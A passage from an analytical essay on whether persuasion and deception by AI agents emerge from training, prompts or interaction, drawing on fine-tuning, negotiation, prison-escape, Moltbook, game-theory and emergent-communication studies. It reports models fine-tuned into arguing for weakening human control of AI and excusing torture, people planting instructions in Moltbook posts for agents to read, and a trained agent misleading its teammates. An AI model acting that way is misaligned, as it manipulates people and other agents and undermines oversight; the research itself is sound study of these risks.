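| Kind of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | After evil examples | After benign persuasion |
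|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The last column matters most because nobody showed the model an argument for a conspiracy theory, yet it became more than twice as likely to make one. When a simulated user called kidnapping and torture incredibly wrong, the original model agreed, but the fine-tuned model objected that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

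The increase from 0% to 4% deserves caution. If the 600 claims divide evenly among the six kinds, it amounts to four claims, and Chang and colleagues don't estimate how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also tested only one small model and one benign dataset, and no human checked the judge's decisions. The judge counted only attempts to persuade someone of the claim, so it ignored arguments against a conspiracy theory. This probably partly explains why the evil fine-tuning reduced persuasion attempts on harmless facts from 91% to 6%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to argue for falsehoods instead.

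The researchers counted only attempts to persuade, so the increase was in the model's inclination to persuade. Earlier work that they cite had already found that models often argue for harmful claims when prompted to. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made Qwen do unprompted what it could probably already do on request. This supports the view that the ability comes from training, but the failure of steering is a problem for the simplest version of that view, which predicts that a small push in the right direction should be enough to bring persuasion out.

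### Agents with something to gain

In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), the listener was another agent with its own aims, unlike in the studies discussed so far. The study paired two copies of a language model as a prisoner and a guard, in a set-up inspired by the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment. The guard's goal was always to keep control of the prison, while the prisoner's was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Each conversation had 19 messages, and the weights stayed fixed throughout. Human readers then recorded whether the prisoner achieved its goal. Two of the five models kept confusing their roles, so the researchers analysed only the other three.

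This experiment is useful because only one of the prisoner's two goals mentioned persuasion. The prompt for escape told the prisoner to convince the guard, while the prompt for yard time told it only to obtain the extra hour. Yet the prisoner often persuaded the guard when it wanted yard time, and often didn't try when its goal was to escape. Prisoners running on Meta's Llama 3 got the extra hour in 65% of conversations. When the goal was escape, they succeeded in about 3% and didn't try in 91%.

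An instruction to persuade was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attempt. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the agents implicitly recognised that an escape was unlikely. Post-training that discourages models from helping with crimes could have the same effect, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Both are compatible with the idea that the situation determines which of its existing behaviours a model shows.

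The timing also supports this view. When Llama 3's prisoners won yard time, 87% of the wins came within their first three messages, which left little room for learning during the conversation. But early success can also mean that the guard was easy to convince. Guards prompted to be humane gave in more often, and abusive ones much less often. The researchers didn't include a prisoner who asked for the hour without giving reasons, so a 65% success rate may reflect the guard's leniency more than the prisoner's skill.

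Campedelli and colleagues also measured abusive language, which appeared even when the prompts gave the agents only roles and goals, with no hostile personality. They take this to suggest that existing models already carry dangerous traits, which is close to the view this section describes. In an expanded version of *I Want to Break Free!* that included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025) again found that the prisoner's goal affected persuasion but not antisocial behaviour.

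Smith and colleagues used a more ordinary situation, in which two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. One agent scored 1 for its user's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no agreement. When the researchers told this agent to persuade, it won the preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline. But 34.9% of the runs ended without a deal, so its average score hardly changed. In most of these failures, the other agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered a compromise that the persuading agent rejected.

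An instruction alone produced this difference, without further training, as one would expect if the agent already had the ability. But the baseline prompt told the agent to negotiate fairly, which may have led it to hold back arguments it would otherwise have used. The gap between 2.7% and 36.3% therefore reflects the difference between two instructions, and doesn't show how hard an agent would push if its prompt named the preferred slot and left the method open.

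Some of the gap may not be due to persuasion. The persuasion prompts were designed to stop the agent from giving up its goal, and a negotiator that refuses every other slot will sometimes get its way without a good argument. It will also fail to reach many deals, as these agents did.

### What the view leaves unexplained

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the view that interaction creates abilities. It shows that language models start out persuasive, which doesn't rule out that interaction could make them more so. None of these researchers let agents adapt to one another over a long period and measured their persuasiveness before and after.

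The political experiments give a reason to expect that models can become more persuasive than ordinary training makes them. The predictor that raised Llama's effect from 6 points to 9 had learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds. Llama could already write those replies, but human text and ordinary post-training hadn't taught it to choose them. The researchers optimised directly for belief change, so this persuasion was designed. But the result suggests that agents able to learn from their own successes and failures might discover something they hadn't learned in training.

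A defender can argue that choosing well among existing replies is still elicitation. This is reasonable for a single message, but it becomes less convincing the further one takes it. A language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, so in this sense it can already write almost any argument. If that were enough to make an ability trained-in, no experiment could show that interaction had added anything. For the view to be testable, its defenders have to say how much effort counts as drawing an ability out. A fair standard is whether a good prompt can produce the ability, rather than whether it appears in the best of a million random replies.

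The standard also has to be demanding enough. The prompt that emphasised facts was 27% more effective than the plain one, so a researcher who tested agents only with the plain prompt could underestimate their initial ability. If the agents then came across the fact-heavy style while talking to one another, the researcher would see them improve and might wrongly conclude that interaction had created the ability.

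It also matters who is being persuaded. Human writing contains a lot about how to persuade people, but much less about how to persuade a language model. What works may differ considerably, since a model doesn't get tired of reading and might accept a confident citation that a person would ignore. If interaction adds anything to what models learned from text, a likely candidate is skill at influencing other models. But training data covers some of this too, because people have written a good deal online about how to get language models to do things.

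The results of Chang and colleagues raise a different difficulty, because a behaviour can come from training without being designed. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant to recommend products wants it to persuade people to buy things, but may not know that it has also become more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. Fine-tuning can therefore produce persuasion that nobody designed, and learning from rewards for other goals may do the same.

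Fine-tuning on examples may change how often a model tries to persuade without much changing its skill. Models in the political experiments became no more convincing after imitating thousands of persuasive conversations, whereas Qwen tried to persuade more often after imitating persuasive arguments. The comparison is loose, because the models differed and the prompts in the political experiments already asked for persuasion.

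This view also allows interaction to contribute to persuasion without an arms race. Developers can train models on records of earlier conversations, and as agents do more routine negotiating, more of those records will be of agents talking to one another. Suppose a company fine-tunes its buying agent on the deals that went best. If the agent won some of them by talking rivals out of their bids, the next version will have more examples of that tactic to imitate and may use it more often. The behaviour would then come from training, as this view holds, on data that interaction produced.

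## The view that many reported cases come from the experiment itself

Researchers who study how agents influence one another have to decide what to tell the agents, what the agents can gain and how to score the result. On the third view, these decisions explain many of the reported cases of emergent persuasion. The agents may have followed a hint in the prompt, repeated a pattern that social scientists have described, or improved slightly on a scale that makes small improvements look large. In cases from outside the laboratory, a person may have written the message attributed to an agent.

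The most thorough debate about this concerns an experiment in which agents settled on names. The agents exchanged no reasons, so the result is closer to conformity than to persuasion. But the two sides disagreed in print about whether a group of language models had produced something new or repeated its training data, and the same question arises for persuasion.

### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model, play a game. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including its partners' choices and the points. The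 prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2, each trying to maximise their own points, and did not mention a group.

Groups running on each of the four models settled on a single letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also settled on one. Agents earned points for agreeing within each pair, but nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. When the only options were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 with an empty memory chose each about half the time, yet all 40 groups ended up with M. The agents almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched to their partner's letter after a mismatch. But when their memories contained mixed results, they treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters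 swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By an agent's third round, these differences had made M the more likely choice overall, and each further match on M reinforced that preference.

Finally, the researchers started groups off in full agreement and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The number needed to convert everyone else varied widely:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the stronger letter | Needed to overturn the weaker letter |
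|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs per condition and a memory of three rounds, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The researchers programmed the committed agents to put pressure on these groups, but they did not design how much pressure each group could withstand.

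### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first is that the simulation code prunes an agent's list of names to the last one that produced a match, which automatically makes later matches on that name more likely and agreement trivial.

It is unclear how much this matters. The original paper describes pruning only in the simple mathematical model that the researchers compared with their language models. But in their reply, the researchers defend the rule as a standard part of the game and do not say that the language models played without it. Either way, pruning treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why the groups preferred M.

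The second objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data includes material that researchers later test it on. Social scientists have published a great deal about coordination games, in which players do best by making the same choice. A model that recognises such a game may reproduce the known result. Barrie and Törnberg described one of these games, the naming game, to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered all three questions correctly, although it did not give the game's name.

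Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer cannot tell whether a group of language models is organising itself or reproducing patterns from the models' training data. Replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols would not help much, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. A completely new game would help, but researchers would then need a new theory of human behaviour to compare the models with. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem arguably affects every simulation in which language models reproduce a known group pattern.

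### What the reply settles

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, agree that data leakage is a serious problem and can ruin some experiments. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, most models produced statements that they were relying on published research. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because knowing about it does not reveal which letter to pick.

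They also asked eight models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If agents with that belief had stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A group acting out a script about reaching and keeping agreement would not have given in to a committed minority. The preference for particular letters also differed between models and did not appear in single agents with empty memories.

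This is a good answer to the objection that the models recalled how the game ends. No textbook reports that groups of Llama 3.1 agents end up with M. Even the agents' second choices leaned very slightly towards Q on average, so a forecast based on them would have been wrong. The researchers had to run the game to learn the outcome, which is what Bedau requires of weak emergence.

The reply does not show that the agents' strategy was new. Most models recommended repeating a successful choice when Barrie and Törnberg asked them, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may have inferred this from prior knowledge. The argument from committed minorities is also weak, because an agent that assumes it has one partner has good reason to change letters when that partner does. General knowledge of coordination games could explain why a committed minority converts other agents, but not how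 large the minority has to be.

Both sides also rely on asking models about the game, but the answers do not show what the models use when they play it. A model that answered that there was only one opponent may just have been repeating the prompt, which mentioned only Player 2.

The group's pattern was therefore emergent, although its members' habits probably came from training and the points rewarded them for matching. Leakage is harder to avoid in experiments on persuasion, because a model's training text contains many examples of what to say to a reluctant buyer, whereas it doesn't show whether a group will choose Q or M.

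### How a score can turn a small gain into a jump

AI researchers also use "emergent" to describe abilities of individual models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Such abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the suddenness often comes from how the abilities are scored.

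Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, so that it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰. It finishes 11% of the time when *p* is 0.80, 35% when *p* is 0.90, and 90% when *p* is 0.99. The two increases in *p* are almost equal, but the completion rate shows a modest gain followed by a much larger one, while the average number of failed steps falls steadily from 2 to 1 to 0.1.

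Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect when models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family did arithmetic. The ability appeared abruptly in the larger models when only a fully correct answer counted, but the same answers showed steady improvement when the score reflected how many characters were wrong. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

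Scoring probably does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a score for multiple-choice questions should reflect how well a model separates right options from wrong ones, and reports that some jumps remain under continuous scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where such jumps remain, including modular arithmetic. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) agrees that continuous measures are needed and still finds abrupt changes.

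The original dispute is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies if an agent improves by training with other agents. Suppose listeners rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and a researcher counts them as persuaded if they finish above 50. If they all start at 40, a speaker who moves them by 9 points persuades nobody, while one who moves them by 11 persuades everybody. Real listeners start at different ratings, which makes the jump more gradual, but it can still be steep if many of them start just below 50. A negotiation in which a speaker has to overcome several objections in a row resembles the ten-step task.

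Small samples can also make an existing ability look new. A speaker that persuades 5% of listeners has about a 36% chance of persuading none of the 20 listeners in a test. A researcher who recorded that zero and then trained the speaker with other agents could credit the interaction with creating an ability that it only improved. The results would match the view that interaction creates abilities, which predicts failure before the training and success after it.

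The objection does not apply to every persuasion score. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a 100-point scale, so no threshold could have inflated their effects. A gain from 35% to 90% is also still real, since the model finishes more tasks, and only the suddenness is misleading. Some outcomes are all-or-nothing in real life too. A rival bidder either withdraws or stays, however gradually its confidence in the bearings declined. A smooth improvement could come from interaction just as easily as a sudden one.

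### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and calling for the end of humanity. Many people took this as evidence of how agents behave without human direction.

People could shape what appeared on Moltbook in several ways. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of Moltbook's social network, notes that the platform had little or no way to verify whether an agent or a person ran an account. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), some people bypassed the checks to run spam campaigns and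 to plant instructions in posts for other agents to read.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-steered accounts from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. Agents on Moltbook typically ran on a schedule, every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes its posting irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as probably autonomous and those above 1 as probably human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

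Li then looked for the first post on each of six widely noticed themes. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first post hostile to humanity came from an account with an unclear rhythm, but hostile posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a shutdown that forced operators to reconnect their agents. Agents' talk of "my human" matched wording in the instructions Moltbook supplied. The origin of the supposed secret languages remained unclear.

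This is useful evidence that people were heavily involved, but the percentages are uncertain because Li had no set of accounts whose operation was known for certain. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time scores about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. One that posts every four hours for a few days but takes a single two-day break can score about 1.5, which makes it look human-influenced unless the analyst excludes the break. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but that is also weak evidence. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first posters, and so few accounts counted as autonomous that four picked at random would include none about half the time.

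Li tries to validate the method with the shutdown but interprets it in two conflicting ways. In one passage, accounts with irregular timing return first because people are reconnecting them. In another, accounts with regular timing return first because they do not need people to reconnect them. Yet the shutdown cancelled every agent's login, so both kinds needed a person's help.

Even an agent that posts without being prompted may be following instructions. Operators write configuration files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* compares the result to a programmable persona. In one condition of an experiment on Moltbook, described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers told agents to express opinions, start conversations and "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent". If one of these agents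 argues with a stranger, the researchers had told it to engage, though not what to argue for.

The clearest case of manipulation on the site has a similar explanation. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all on a single day, and when several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that people had brought tricks from human social media, not that agents had learned manipulation from one another.

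### Whether the agents on Moltbook influenced one another

Knowing who started a theme does not show whether it changed the agents that read it. In a separate study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents adapted to the community. They turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar posts had similar numbers. The average post soon became nearly the same from day to day, but individual posts stayed very different from one another. Agents barely responded to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, which Li and colleagues call "interaction without influence". No account remained influential for long.

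This counts against the idea that agents will influence one another if enough of them are put together, but it does not rule out persuasion. An agent could change its position on one claim and still post about the same subjects. Li and colleagues also assume that no people were in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence of human steering. If operators or their files kept telling agents what to post, the agents might seem resistant to persuasion even if they could be persuaded. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites contrary evidence that agents shifted their posts towards what earned upvotes. That would be a response to the community, but not necessarily to anyone's argument.

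The agents also had few opportunities to persuade. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that such patterns may reflect a thin imitation of human social media, or a social life among agents that looks very different from ours.

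Counting persuasive language does not avoid these problems. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action. At most, this figure counts attempts at persuasion. People may have written some of them, and the figure does not show whether any agent acted on them.

### What survives a leading set-up

Defenders of the reported cases can accept that a prompt led an agent towards persuasion and still hold that the persuasion happened. If an agent told to take initiative talks another into installing harmful software, the harm is the same whether the first agent's skill came from interaction, training or the prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues take emergence to mean group-wide coordination that arises from local interactions without central control, and this definition does not specify where the agents' habits came from. Li attributes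 most of Moltbook's famous themes to people but still thinks the behaviour of its autonomous agents deserves study.

This answer is fair for questions about what agents might do in use, since real agents also have prompts, roles and goals, and a company may well tell its buying agent to take initiative. But a leading prompt still undermines the claim that the persuasion arose without being designed, and the behaviour is then a poor guide to how often agents with more neutral instructions would do the same. The answer also does not help if a person rather than an agent wrote the message, or if the only surprise was a jump that the scoring produced.

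An experiment's set-up can also lead agents toward persuasion without mentioning it. In the prison experiment by Campedelli and colleagues, the guard controlled access to the yard and the prisoner could do nothing but talk, so persuasion was almost the only way for the prisoner to get an extra hour there.

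## When talk between agents with different interests can change behaviour

The guard in that experiment could have ignored everything the prisoner said. Listeners often should ignore a speaker who wants something from them, because such a speaker has a reason to say whatever will get it. Game theorists, who study decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do, have worked out the conditions under which a rational listener should pay attention anyway. Without those conditions, interaction can produce persuasion only when listeners make mistakes.

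### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that does not itself lower the speaker's payoff, does not bind the speaker and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel gave the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message, and the listener then makes a choice that affects them both.

Suppose a seller's agent knows the condition of a used lathe as a number between 0 (scrap) and 1 (as new), with every value equally likely. The buyer's agent has to estimate the number, and does best when its estimate is exactly right. The seller's agent does best when the estimate is too high by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. An even higher estimate would be worse for the seller, because a badly disappointed buyer will return the lathe. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the buyer's estimate and its own preferred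 estimate.

Let *b* be 0.05. Honest reporting cannot last, because if the buyer took every number at face value, a seller whose lathe was in condition 0.60 would report 0.65. A buyer who expected this would subtract 0.05, the seller would then add more, and they would never settle on a fixed amount of exaggeration.

Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer messages can last in equilibrium, meaning a pair of habits that neither side can improve on by changing its own habit alone. In such an equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. In a *Corrigendum* to the paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands.

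The widths of the intervals follow from what a seller at a boundary would prefer. A buyer who knows only the interval does best to estimate its midpoint. A seller whose lathe lies on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or sellers just to one side of it would switch. This seller most wants the buyer to estimate the boundary plus *b*, so that value must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has width *w* and the upper one width *v*, the midpoints are *w*/2 below the boundary and *v*/2 above it, and the point halfway between them is (*v* − *w*)/4 above it. Setting this equal to *b* gives *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 in this case.

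Three intervals of widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4 add up to 1 if *w* is 0.133. With four intervals, the added widths alone would come to 1.2, which is more than the whole range. At most three distinct messages can therefore survive:

| True condition of the lathe | What the seller reports | The buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | Poor | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | Fair | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | Good | 0.733 |

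A larger bias allows fewer messages. With two intervals, 2*w* + 4*b* must equal 1, which is possible only if *b* is below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, the buyer learns nothing and estimates 0.5 whatever the seller reports. Game theorists call this babbling. It is an equilibrium at any bias, even zero, because the seller has no reason to make its reports informative if the buyer ignores them, and the buyer has no reason to use them if they are uninformative. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, treats babbling as the counterpart of a communication channel that learning agents ignore.

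The three messages reduce the buyer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The seller gains too, but only because the buyer's estimates follow the truth more closely. If a buyer understands the seller's habits, its estimates of the lathes' condition must average 0.5, the true average, whatever messages the seller uses, so the messages can't make it think better of the lathes in general.

Both would gain even more if the seller were fully honest, and the seller's average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025. But the seller cannot achieve this by promising to be honest, because it would be tempted to break the promise when selling the next lathe.

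### Bayesian persuasion

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a speaker could achieve by committing in advance to a rule for what it reveals. The listener in their model knows exactly what the speaker wants and is Bayesian, meaning it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without any evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants.

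The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. He chooses in advance which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and the law requires him to report the result. Of 100 defendants, his best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees a result pointing to guilt knows that half of the defendants with that result are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

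The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, made up of 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40. The prosecutor gains because she would acquit a defendant who is 30% likely to be guilty, just as she would acquit one who is certainly innocent. He therefore loses no convictions by making her certain of innocence in 40 cases, and this lets him raise her belief to the threshold for conviction in the other 60. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she decides 70 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

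This outcome depends on commitment. Suppose the prosecutor sees the result in private and can report anything. In the 40 cases where it points to innocence, he would do better to report guilt. The judge knows this, so she no longer learns anything from a report of guilt. Her belief in guilt stays at 30% and she acquits everyone, including the 30 who are guilty. The lathe seller could convey something with cheap talk because it wanted the buyer's estimate to be roughly right. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, so he shares no such interest with the judge.

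Hard evidence can partly replace commitment. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) calls this one of the two main approaches to direct communication, alongside cheap talk. If the prosecutor knows the truth and can prove guilt wherever it exists, he proves it in the 30 guilty cases, and the judge takes his silence in the others as a sign of innocence.

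| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| Say anything, without proof | 0% |
| Prove guilt if it exists, or stay silent | 30% |
| Commit to an investigation and report its result | 60% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor still wins convictions in 60% of cases if he is allowed to hide results but not forge them, provided the judge knows which investigation he ordered, because she will then assume that a missing result was bad for him. They also prove that no other form of communication would get him more convictions from a rational judge. If a simulated prosecutor won 75% of such cases over a long run, the judge would have to be making mistakes.

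Selective evidence of this kind helps only in some situations. If the lathe seller could commit to a policy, it would choose full honesty, because the buyer's estimate moves smoothly with what the buyer believes. The prosecutor gains from mixing guilty and innocent defendants because the judge's decision jumps at 50%. A rival bidder that must withdraw or stay is more like the judge than the buyer.

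### The conditions for persuasion

Both models exclude threats and payments, so they concern persuasion and deception but not coercion. They imply that a speaker can change a listener's behaviour only if at least one of four conditions holds.

First, talk can change behaviour when the two sides' interests partly coincide. In the earlier bearings example, the speaker wants its rival to withdraw however reliable the seller is, so the rival should ignore an unsupported claim about late shipments. But if bidding against each other would cost both agents money, each has a reason to reveal which of two lots it will bid for and to believe what the other says.

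Talk can also change behaviour when the listener can check the evidence, even if the agents' interests are opposed. If the rival can look up the delivery records, the speaker can use the late shipments to persuade it. Silence is informative too, because a rival that knows the speaker has seen the records can infer that the shipments were on time if the speaker doesn't mention them.

A speaker can also be believed if it has committed itself to a policy or has a reputation to lose. Commitment can come from law, as in the prosecutor's case, or from a public procedure. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a medical trial, where researchers must register the design before they enrol anyone. Reputation can have a similar effect if the same agents keep meeting. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses a repeated game in which a seller gains 1 from every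 sale, whatever the product's quality. The buyer loses by buying a bad product and can't identify one in advance.

Suppose 30% of the products are good and a buyer that catches the seller lying never believes it again. A lie wins one extra sale, while honesty is worth 0.3 sales in each later round, so the seller gains from honesty only if at least four more rounds are likely. If both sides know which round is the last, reputation may not keep the seller honest at all. The seller has no future sales to lose in the last round, so the buyer should not believe it then. That removes the seller's reason to be honest in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

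A speaker may avoid lying to protect its reputation, or for other reasons, such as a dislike of lying. In Kartik's model, the penalty for lying grows the further the message is from the truth. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be post-training that penalises false statements.

If none of these conditions holds, persuasion requires a listener that is not fully rational. Such a listener may take messages at face value, underestimate how selective the speaker is, or have formed its habits by dealing with more honest speakers. The two theoretical limits then no longer apply, so the seller can raise the buyer's average estimate and the prosecutor can win more than 60% of his cases.

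### Agents that invented their own signals

To find out what interaction can create by itself, researchers have trained agents without any human text and watched whether useful messages appeared.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a random collection of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each kind of item, but not how much the other did. They took turns making proposals, and either could accept the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. In some versions, the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others, they could exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and committed the sender to nothing. Selfish agents got a reward based only on the value of their own share, while prosocial agents got the total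 value of both shares.

The selfish agents did not learn to use the symbols. Most of their messages consisted of one repeated symbol. They achieved 75% of the highest possible joint value when they could exchange only symbols, compared with 77% when they could not communicate. When they could also see each other's proposals, they reached 87%. The prosocial agents reached 99% with symbols alone, compared with 95% without communication.

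Cao and colleagues also tested whether the messages contained any information by training other networks to guess the agents' hidden values from them. For the two selfish agents, the guesses were right 21% and 25% of the time, barely better than the 20% for blank messages. In the prosocial pairs, they were right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second, but only 26% for the one that moved first. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, although nobody had assigned these roles.

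Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, and saw this as agreeing with Crawford and Sobel. They read Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, which is too strong, because in the lathe example interests diverge and communication with three messages is still possible. Babbling is also always an equilibrium, so Cao and colleagues' agents may have got stuck in it. Cao and colleagues suspected that the one-off games partly explained the result, since agents that don't remember earlier games cannot punish a liar.

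In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues studied a game in which a speaker and a listener each had a target on a circle. The speaker sent a message, the listener picked a point, and each agent lost more the further that point was from its own target. By moving the targets apart, the researchers could shift the game gradually from full cooperation to full conflict. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to communicate when their interests conflicted only partly, but they communicated less as the conflict grew. The researchers also got selfish agents to communicate in the negotiation game after changing it so that both sides could benefit, so the earlier failure came from the game, and selfishness alone does not prevent communication.

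Natasha Jaques and colleagues tried a different remedy in 2019, using games in which agents share a resource that each is tempted to exploit. Cheap talk alone had failed in these games too, according to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). Jaques and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for influencing others. At each step, the training procedure compared what another agent did with what it would probably have done if the first agent had acted differently. The reward increased with the size of the difference. Groups trained this way earned more in total, and when the reward applied to messages, the agents developed signals that helped them coordinate.

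The reward for influence was direct, so this does not count as undesigned persuasion. But the reward did not specify in which direction to push the others, and they stayed free to ignore messages that did not help them. An agent could therefore earn the reward by being useful, and that is mostly what happened. Rewarding agents for influence need not produce manipulation if the listeners keep learning and share some interests with the speaker.

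Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok created nearly the opposite situation in 2020. They first trained a team of agents to cooperate on tasks such as covering an area, using a network that passed messages among them. They then stopped the team from learning and trained one agent to maximise only its own reward. It learned to send misleading messages that changed where the others went, and did much better than the cooperative agents. When the team could learn again, it recovered much of its lost performance.

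This is a strong case of influence that nobody instructed and that could not have come from human text. It was rewarded only indirectly, through the extra area the agent covered. But it worked by misleading the others, so it was deception rather than persuasion, and it relied on the fourth condition. The listeners had learned to trust messages from teammates with the same goal, and they couldn't adjust when one teammate's goal changed. The agent also had an unusual advantage because the channel let the training procedure calculate how a small change in its messages would change the other agents' actions, which speakers normally can't know about their listeners.

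These agents communicated in short strings of symbols or lists of numbers, so they could not argue by giving reasons or citing evidence. The experiments show that interaction can create both informative and misleading signals, but agents would need a much richer channel to develop an ability to find convincing reasons.

### A speaker that never stops learning

Equilibrium theory describes which strategies could last, but not which ones agents would learn. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied this question in Crawford and Sobel's game. The speaker used a simple form of reinforcement learning. It kept a running estimate of how well each message had worked in each situation, usually sent the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another at random. The listener always knew the speaker's current strategy and gave the best possible response.

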